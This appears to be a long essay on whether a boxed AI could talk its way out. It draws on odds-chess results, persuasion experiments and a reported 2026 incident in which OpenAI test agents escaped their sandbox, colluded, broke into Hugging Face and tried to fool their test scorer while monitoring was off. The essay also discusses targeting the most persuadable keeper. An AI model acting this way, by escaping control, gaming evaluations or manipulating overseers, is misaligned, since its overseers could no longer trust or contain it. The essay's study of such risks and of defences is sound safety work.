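Kaufman himself thought that a missing piece matters more the stronger the players are, although the pawn rule treats it as the same handicap whoever is playing. In a passage that titotal quotes, he valued a knight at about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, 600 when that player is rated around 1800, and perhaps 50 for average eight-year-olds. Children that age lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters.

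### An amateur beats Stockfish

In 2023 titotal tested the idea against Stockfish 14, an ordinary top engine with an estimated rating of 3549. titotal's rating was about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The formula gives a player with that rating about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, each side won two games. At rook odds, titotal lost about twenty games before drawing one, and needed about thirty more to win one. The few games at knight odds were hopeless for titotal.

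The winning method was to avoid terrible mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 against 18, which is 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is harder to use because it sits in the corner until late in the game. By the time titotal's rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

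titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen.

The pawn rule predicted this result badly. It rates Stockfish without its queen at about 1750, so a player rated 1100 should have scored about 2%, but the player scored 90%. Luck could not explain a difference that large, even over only ten games.

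The likelier explanation is that Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply. That works very well in an even game. When the engine is a queen down, though, every move loses against the best replies, so it has little basis for choosing a move that sets a trap, even one that titotal might well have missed.

### Engines that play for mistakes

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between play that can't be beaten and play that exploits an opponent. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time can't be beaten in the long run, but doesn't beat anybody either, even an opponent who always picks rock. Choosing paper every time beats that opponent, but risks losing if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela's odds versions take this kind of risk. They avoid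 exchanges, even when this means retreating to a worse square, and they steer towards pawn structures that people have little experience with.

Leela's developers got this behaviour by changing the engine's training opponent. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained it on knight-odds games against another engine that imitated strong human play. The new version then played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with fifteen minutes each plus ten seconds a move, and won fourteen games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result at that speed was by Komodo Dragon, another top engine, which won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters.

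Looking further ahead can make an engine worse at odds chess. An engine like Leela tries out a move, then a reply, then another move, and mostly explores the replies that look strongest. The longer it searches, the better its imagined opponent plays, and the fewer traps seem worth setting. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solves this with a small change. On the opponent's turns, the engine searches normally for a set number of tries, then fixes each reply's probability at its share of those tries. If the limit is ten and the engine has tried one reply seven times and another three times, it keeps assuming a 70% chance of the first and 30% of the second, even if it later finds that the first one loses. Its own moves still get the full search, so it looks further ahead than the opponent it imagines.

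Joshi tried both methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The extra thinking eventually hurt with ordinary search but kept helping with the frozen opponent. Switching to the frozen opponent gained Leela's odds bots about 150 points against people online.

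Person1 is right that he can always say no, so a keeper who plays best will win. An AI that expected best play would have no reason to prefer one argument to another, since all of them would fail. But if it expected an ordinary person, it would look for the argument that ordinary people handle worst. Keepers have a winning strategy, but we can't infer from this how often they will follow it.

### What the odds engines have done

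Kaufman reported the first startling results in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* in early October 2024. The knight-odds engine had won 164 games, drawn five and lost none against people rated 2400 or more on Lichess, with at least three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. He recalled that about ten years earlier, most people on the same forum had thought this would never be possible.

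The strongest players in the world didn't do much better. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* covers sixteen quick games at knight odds. Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, won the first, drew two and lost thirteen. "It's like I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all," he said. Other players from the world's top fifty had scored 4% in eighty games without a win. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura later tried rook odds, expecting the bigger handicap to make more of a difference, but still lost by 9.5 to 4.5.

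Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over thirty consecutive games against Leela. Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. The first 300 games, mostly with three minutes each, were so one-sided that Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz (games of a few minutes), won the prize, by 20 to 14 overall. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close.

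Kaufman put the bot's performance in those slower games at about 2582, based on the opponents' FIDE blitz ratings. The same games gave 2614 based on their slow-chess FIDE ratings, 2860 on Lichess's blitz scale and 3036 on Chess.com's. These four numbers are consistent, because a rating describes a player only relative to others in the same pool. The knight-odds bot's 2024 performance, close to 3300, was on the Lichess scale, so it isn't comparable with the 2582. The 2614 doesn't mean that the bot would play that well in a slow game, because the games were blitz and only the opponents' ratings came from slow chess.

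The pawn rule predicts a rating of about 2300 for this handicap, since a queen for a knight is worth six pawns, or 1200 points, and 3500 minus 1200 is 2300. A player rated 2582 should then have scored 84% against the bot, but such a player would actually have about broken even. Part of this gap comes from the speed of the games. The next table compares the rule with Leela's level on roughly the FIDE scale. The two slow-game numbers are Leela Chess Zero's estimate for knight odds and its measured performance at rook odds.

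| Leela gives up | Pawn rule, from 3500 | In blitz | In slow games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 2900 | No figure | About 2600 |
| A rook | 2500 | 2909 | 2321 |
| A queen for a knight | 2300 | 2582 | No figure |
| A queen | 1700 | A little under 2400 | No figure |

The forum post's rule of 200 rating points per point of material overestimated the engine's strength at knight and rook odds in slow games and greatly underestimated it in blitz. The rule also exaggerates how much each further piece matters. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggested about 70 rating points per point of material when comparing handicaps. By that measure, going from knight odds to queen odds lowers Leela's rating by about 420 points, compared with 1,200 under the forum post's rule.

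So the forum's grandmaster would still be the favourite against an engine playing without its queen, but in blitz he would score about 64% rather than 99.7%. He would do much better with more time. In late 2024 the queen-odds bot's level ranged from 2000 to 2700 depending on the speed, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to score 95% against an opponent rated 2000.

The public records probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that graphs human results at fourteen handicaps, suggests that people who start winning regularly get bored or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay. Some also copy the engine's quick pace and play worse than they would against a person. This is less of a problem for the prize challenge and the grandmaster games, where everyone was trying hard.

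### More time helps the human

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, thought the fast games proved very little because people make silly errors at that speed (Whittington 2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*). He asked for games of thirty minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that strong players wouldn't play long games for a small prize and that cheating would be harder to detect, but he accepted that the bot's performance would fall by several hundred points in longer games.

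An earlier test at rook odds took place at a club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players took part, with ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move, and most of them faced Leela without a rook. Leela moved at blitz speed while playing up to twelve games at once, so the humans got nearly all of the extra time. It won eighteen of the rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. The humans' average rating was 2166, which gave Leela a performance rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in its earlier blitz games against the world's top fifty.

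That is a difference of almost 600 points, so someone who broke even with Leela in the slow games would score about 3% in blitz. Leela Chess Zero notes that slow games usually improve human play by about 500 points, so the handicap seems to increase the benefit of extra time. The real gap may be a little smaller, because twelve of the seventeen rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

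Time didn't make the game easy, either. Nobody won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela slowly reduced the human's advantage until one serious mistake made the game close.

A keeper should therefore want to think away from the conversation, without a time limit. The AI-box game prevents this by letting the AI player skip any delay, so the game is more like blitz chess. A real AI might also use the extra time, as Leela could have if its operators had let it search longer, but the keeper can decide how much time each side gets.

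Practice also helped the humans. Xiong lost on his first day and said his many fast games against the queen-odds bot had been useful. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* lost his first few games at queen odds, but gradually worked out how to play and got above 50% after about seventy games. A keeper might learn in the same way, but only if his early mistakes didn't let the AI out.

### The human needs only a draw

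Leela also allows draws readily, and this weakness matters even more for the box. In October 2024 Pablo Restrepo, a forum member rated 2082 on Lichess, drew a game against the same knight-odds bot that hadn't lost to anybody rated above 2400. For his last sixty-four moves he moved his king back and forth between the same two squares. Leela moved its pieces around on its own side of the board, and the game ended under the rule that a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Kaufman thanked Restrepo for games that showed how readily the bots allowed draws.

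Participants in the prize challenge also noticed this, but draws were little use to them because they needed a winning score. A keeper, however, succeeds whenever the AI is still in the box at the end, so the next table counts a draw as a success for the human. Some of Nakamura's games at rook odds are probably also in the row for the world's top fifty.

| Human side | Leela gives up | Speed | Leela won, drew, lost | Human didn't lose |
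|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess players rated 2400 or more | Knight | Blitz or slower | 164, 5, 0 | 3% |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 13, 2, 1 | 19% |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes | 14, 2, 2 | 22% |
| World's top fifty | Rook | Blitz | 39, 11, 9 | 34% |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 7, 5, 2 | 50% |
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 minutes | 18, 8, 5 | 42% |

Most of these people were presumably trying to win. If they had only wanted to avoid losing, they would probably have done better, though strong grandmasters would still have lost many games at knight odds.

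The reason Leela allows easy draws applies less well to a boxed AI. Leela's search assumes the human is good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so if the opening goes badly, it rates a draw as a fair result and accepts it. For an AI trying to get out, a draw is worth the same as a loss. It would keep taking risks where Leela settles for a draw, and some of those risks would go wrong and might get it switched off.

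Some chess positions, called fortresses, are drawn no matter what the stronger side does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but a wall of blocked pawns keeps them out, and Black only has to keep moving his king. A beginner can see that White can't make progress. Stockfish, which the post rates at 3700, still evaluates the position as winning for White until the fifty-move limit approaches. The strict boxes that Chalmers and others recommended are attempts to build a fortress, where the AI's skill would not help it get out. The post also warns against taking too much comfort from this, since Stockfish beats every human despite its blind spot.

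### How far the comparison goes

A box differs from a chessboard in ways that help each side. An odds engine "cannot win, or even draw" unless the human blunders, as Graham Laight put it in the same thread as Whittington, so it depends on its opponent having to keep making decisions. A chess player must answer every move before his time runs out, even when every legal move makes his position worse, but a keeper can leave or refuse.

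Other differences help the AI. Leela can't hide a piece, bribe its opponent or persuade Nakamura that losing is the right thing to do. The rules of chess are also fixed and complete, while a keeper may not have thought of every way the AI could gain from a conversation. A reader of the forum estimate suggested comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and go, which allow progressively more strategy, and expected that continuing the series would lead to a less comforting conclusion than chess alone.

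Leela also had far more practice than a boxed AI could expect. It trained on games against an imitation of human players, and losing a game had no consequences for it, whereas an AI whose first attempt fails may not get another. On the other hand, Leela learned to exploit people in general and, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out, doesn't study its individual opponent. A version that looked up its opponent's past games could presumably do better.

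The comparison's biggest weakness is that nobody can measure the keeper's advantages in chess material. The chess results are alarming if holding the only key is worth a knight, but reassuring if it is worth two bishops and two knights. One reader of that post had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess in his life and had lost repeatedly at queen odds, but he won within about nine games when Leela started without those four pieces.

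Chess rules out the two simplest positions in the argument, that greater skill always wins and that people can safely judge by intuition how large a handicap is enough to beat it. A large enough handicap has so far beaten any engine, and experts who had studied the game all their lives were wrong about knight odds for decades. The post raises different concerns about boxing, namely that people will struggle to tell good research by an AI from research that only looks good, and that they will keep making a boxed AI cleverer whenever it fails to solve their problem.

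### Keepers with AI tools of their own

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that comparisons like this one set up the wrong contest, because a chess player has to play alone, while people facing a dangerous AI will use every tool they have, including other AI systems. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes its tests, from AI that pursues its own plans over years. They think the fair comparison is between a long-term AI and people helped by short-term AI, and they expect the long-term AI to have no great advantage because the distant future is too unpredictable for superior planning to help much.

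In odds chess, a player with an extra queen and a copy of Stockfish would easily beat Leela, which is why Kaufman refused to pay anyone he suspected of using an engine. On AI risk, titotal similarly suggested that a weaker AI that people can control might beat a much stronger one that they can't, if the weaker one has enough of a head start in resources, so the keeper's assistant may not have to be as clever as the AI in the box.

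In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess engines regularly beat engines playing alone. But Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human half of each team would now be superfluous. A keeper with a good enough assistant would be superfluous too. He would do best to follow its advice even when he found the prisoner more convincing, so the safety of the box would depend on whether the assistant was reliable. If the assistant was anywhere near as capable as the prisoner, somebody would have to establish that it was safe, which is the problem the box was meant to solve.

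Chess players can trust Stockfish because it has won a great many games, and a won game is easy to recognise. No assistant that judges whether to release an AI has a similar record. A keeper could avoid some of this difficulty by giving the assistant a narrower job, such as warning him whenever the conversation turns towards release. He could also let it veto a release but never approve one, so that a bad assistant could keep a safe AI in the box but couldn't let a dangerous one out.

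Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term planning has the same limit as the argument from chaos, since the AI has to win its release only once. They expect AI to excel at short, well-defined tasks, and getting through one conversation is such a task. They make an exception for manipulating people, which they compare to trying to talk a dog out of its bone, where being far more intelligent than the dog is little help. That is a fair point about talking, but most dog owners can get the bone by offering other food in exchange.

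## Experiments on how far AI can persuade people

Barak and Edelman doubted that far greater intelligence would help an AI manipulate people, but the argument from the role-played games assumes that a superintelligence would persuade at least as well as the human who plays it. Although nobody can test a superintelligence, researchers have run large trials in which existing models and skilled people compete to change strangers' minds.

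### Against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The software paired them at random with a human or an AI and didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

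To find good human opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and hired the best 87. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders in each group won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
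|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they improved by only about a point, which could be chance.

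In the fourth experiment, each participant got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion caused by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This fading matters less for an AI in a box, because its keeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to let it out.

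### Covert and open argument

The people in these trials had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an AI that had to find its own chances to raise the subject. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The rest had only the ordinary chatbot.

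Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If support for a payment of $1,500 a month counted as a vote, the covert chatbot would have gained 1 vote per 100 people, too few to distinguish from none, and the open conversation would have gained 21 per 100.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across it. This only partly explains the chatbot's weaker effect, because even the users it reached shifted their views only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

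This is mildly reassuring about an AI that drops hints into its useful answers over many months, at least if it's no better at persuading people that way than current models are. But it's bad news for the keeper in the AI-box game, who has to sit through the kind of open conversation that does persuade people.

A model can also change people's minds without being asked to. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six models that had not been instructed to persuade. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views, though the typical change was only about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier exercises where citizens studied balanced material and questioned experts, so much of the change may have been learning. The result still supports Chalmers's point that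 consulting an AI lets it influence you.

### Listeners who lose money by giving in

People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, but a keeper who is persuaded could lose a great deal. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues put people closer to the keeper's position by paying them for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Each quiz taker chatted with a partner who argued for one of two answers, which was sometimes wrong. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

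People followed the AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67.5% of the time and the paid humans 59.9% of the time. These figures overstate the persuasion, because many people would have chosen the same answer anyway. Accuracy is a better guide. Quiz takers got 70% right when working alone, 55% when Claude was misleading them and 62% when a human was. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans by about 8, even though quiz takers lost money by answering wrongly.

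Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it. The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek v3 was better than humans at misleading people but not clearly better at persuasion overall.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who caught a human doing the same thing kept trusting their partner about as much as before.

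That looks encouraging for keepers who guard an AI for a long time, but Claude couldn't choose when to mislead. The experimenters made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had many chances to catch it. A boxed AI could answer honestly for years and deceive its keepers only once, when it asked to leave.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real political advertising. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025 with 19,145 people and seven models. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated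 5.9 for an advertisement the Yale researchers had tested earlier.

The videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat ran to seven turns, so some of the chatbots' lead may come from having people's attention for longer. But an earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older model, found no clear difference between chatbot and human persuasion, so the newer models do seem to have overtaken humans.

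The models weren't equally persuasive. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four despite its strong reported result on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its developer, xAI, had reported a score of about 51%, roughly double that of an OpenAI model released three months before Grok 4.

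### What made the messages work

Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the AI's lead came from the amount it wrote. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters sent 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims shifted opinions more. The claims didn't have to be true, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

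At human length and speed, the AI was about as good as a well-prepared champion. The rest of its advantage came from being able to send more text, which is closer to a resource than to skill, and in a box the keeper controls that resource. He can limit the AI to fifty words at a time and make it wait. This wouldn't make him safe, because the slowed-down AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, but it is easy to do and has been tested.

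The other studies complicate this explanation. Chen and colleagues found that telling the models to rely on facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude was helped by often expressing total certainty, but the AIs in Hackenburg's trials used fewer words expressing such certainty than the human persuaders did.

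Chen and colleagues also saw bigger shifts in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, and smaller ones where it rebutted what they said. Nobody assigned those approaches at random, so the cause may run the other way. A chatbot probably rebuts more when its listener is already resisting. Since the studies don't agree on which approach persuades best, a keeper can't protect himself just by watching for one style of argument.

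### From an opinion to a release

Current models persuade strangers better than skilled humans do, at least in short text conversations. That makes it quite plausible that a superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that either could persuade a keeper who has decided to refuse.

None of the people in these trials had promised to resist persuasion. Most were giving an opinion on a policy they had no power over, and even the donors were deciding about a pound they had just been given. Someone can move from 30 to 43 on an opinion scale without doing anything, but a keeper can't partly release an AI. He has to take one action that he has promised not to take, and he knows that the AI benefits.

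A few findings suggest that a committed and well-informed listener would be harder to persuade. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with more extreme views, although this depended on how Velez and colleagues did the analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 among people who knew more. But even a voter with strong opinions differs from a gatekeeper whose job is to refuse.

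Other differences make the trials too reassuring. The AIs were far short of superintelligence, and a typical conversation in Hackenburg's trials lasted fourteen minutes, compared with at least two hours in the AI-box game and perhaps years in a real box. A boxed AI would also get to know its keeper. Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, and an AI that persuaded its keeper a little more each day might do much better than these results suggest.

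### The average keeper and the weakest one

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 went from complete opposition to complete support while the other 87 didn't change their minds at all. If opening the box takes a shift of 50 points, 13 people would open it in the second case and nobody would in the first.

A laboratory would want to know how many people moved a very long way, and counting the people who change sides doesn't show that either. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation moved people by an average of only about half a point on a five-point scale, yet it converted 21 people in 100. Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against, so somebody who moved one step, from neutral to mild support, counted as a convert.

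Suppose that the average shift is 13 points, that individual shifts follow a bell curve around it, and that a keeper opens the box if he moves at least 50 points. The risk then depends mostly on how much people differ:

| Standard deviation of the shifts | One keeper moves 50 points | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 15 points | 0.7% | 7% |
| 25 points | 7% | 51% |

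The average keeper is the same in every row and always refuses. If any one of the ten keepers can open the box alone, the AI needs to win over only the most persuadable one, and it can spend its time finding out who that is.

People differ in how easily an AI persuades them, though it's hard to say by how much. Quiz takers followed Claude anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time, but with only ten questions, luck alone would produce a good deal of that range. If everyone had been equally likely to follow Claude on each question, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The actual figure was 20, so luck accounted for roughly half of the variance. A laboratory that used a ten-question test to decide which staff were too gullible to guard an AI would therefore misjudge some of them.

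### Could an AI do the keeper's job?

An AI keeper would be much easier to test than a human one, because a laboratory could run it through thousands of trial conversations. Cleverness turns out to be a poor guide to choosing a model for the job.

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave six leading models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing a bargain without falling for a scam, and picking the right repair for faulty software. Working alone, the models solved about 70% of the tasks. When an AI adviser tried to mislead them, their success rate fell by an average of 41 percentage points. Models that did better alone weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice. The correlation was 0.28, which could easily be chance with so few models and only 24 tasks. Resistance also varied across tasks within a single model,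 with Claude Opus 4.8's success rate falling by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the software tasks.

The models could usually tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, they gave bad advice an average of −0.47 and good advice 0.54. But they tended to follow the bad advice anyway unless something made them judge it first. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by having a model rate each proposed action without seeing the adviser's arguments for it. This resembles a box in which the people who can release the AI never read its conversations. It has a similar drawback, because the protected models benefited less from good advice. Their success rate with a helpful adviser fell by about 17 points.

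Persuading and resisting are also largely separate abilities. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had models play a game in which one tries to talk another out of its money. They found only a weak correlation (0.33) between being good at asking and being good at refusing. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) used the same game for a tournament of 1,049 matches among fifteen models. The model holding the money started with $100 and was told to keep as much as it could, though it could give money away if that seemed reasonable.

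Which model held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, while which model asked for it explained only 2%. With a few extreme models excluded, the figures were 22% and 4%. The holder's greater influence in this game fits Person1's view of the box better than Person2's. However, all the askers were current models, and the gap between them and a superintelligence would be much larger than any gap between models in the tournament.

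The holder gave away nothing in 47% of matches and everything in 11%. Holders who first gave $5 or less went on to lose the whole sum in 4% of matches, while those who first gave $25 to $50 lost it all in 80%. A large first gift may be a sign that the holder is easy to persuade rather than the cause of the later loss. Either way, a keeper's first exception would be a good time to replace him.

The two teams disagree somewhat about the best defence. Sadab and colleagues found that the models that turned down the opening request lost the least, while Sakhawat and colleagues found that asking for verification worked better than refusing outright. The keeper of a boxed AI can use both defences by refusing at first and checking later.

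Training can quickly change a model's resistance in either direction. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary persuasive conversations, the share of its money that it gave away rose from 12% to 84%, though the training wasn't meant to weaken it. They trained another small model to imitate two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. A laboratory could build a stubborn keeper this way, but it could also weaken one by accident while teaching it something else, so it would have to retest the keeper after every change. If it made copies of its best keeper, an argument that worked on one would probably work on the others.

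## What happened when real AI systems left their test environments

In July 2026, a group of AI models escaped an isolated test environment without persuading anyone to let them out. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can attack software. The models worked on virtual computers with no direct internet access, only a limited link for fetching approved software. They got into OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

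Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

### From the first signs to disclosure

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports the contact on 17 July.

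| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet and exchange messages with other agents, neither of which it should be able to do |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and the security team starts repairs |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
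| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

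Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which was responsible for the AI systems. Hugging Face had already found the intruders and gone to the police while OpenAI was still asking about its own data.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI (2026) later said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought OpenAI was lucky that the models had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

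OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. The new state laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

### Whether the models went rogue

Many headlines called the models rogue, but Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated on a test, not run amok. Hobbhahn thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and did not imply that the model had developed malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

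The two men mostly agree about the facts but disagree about how much of a request is implicit. Knowing the agents' exact instructions would help, but Forlini notes that OpenAI left them out of its report.

Evidence published in August, after both men had spoken, favours Hobbhahn. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then carried on because the goal was to find a solution. Other agents came across the same plan, called it unethical and refused to take part. So at least some of the models could tell that the attack went beyond the request.

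The investigation also found that the models' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first thought that they broke in to steal the answers. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks, and then worried that the scorer would catch them cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

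About 1,200 agents helped each other cheat and 700 of them joined the attack, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Some drifted from their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting information for the group. The investigators didn't report any agent that wanted to be free. Their evidence is limited, since nearly all of it covers the single week that OpenAI defined as relevant.

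The difficulty of the test seems to have mattered a great deal. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing time than its customers get. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

### How the keepers missed it

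OpenAI had the hardware, the off switch and a program that reads a model's written reasoning and warns staff about bad behaviour, but the program wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully watches the agents its staff use for coding, but doesn't by default monitor the separate system where it tests models. OpenAI had also tested the models without many of the safeguards its public products have, to measure what the models could do at full strength. The models with the fewest restrictions therefore got less supervision than the coding agents.

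Someone had noticed the problem in May. But the people in charge of the response in July didn't know about the agents' messages to each other or understand what they meant, so they treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests resume.

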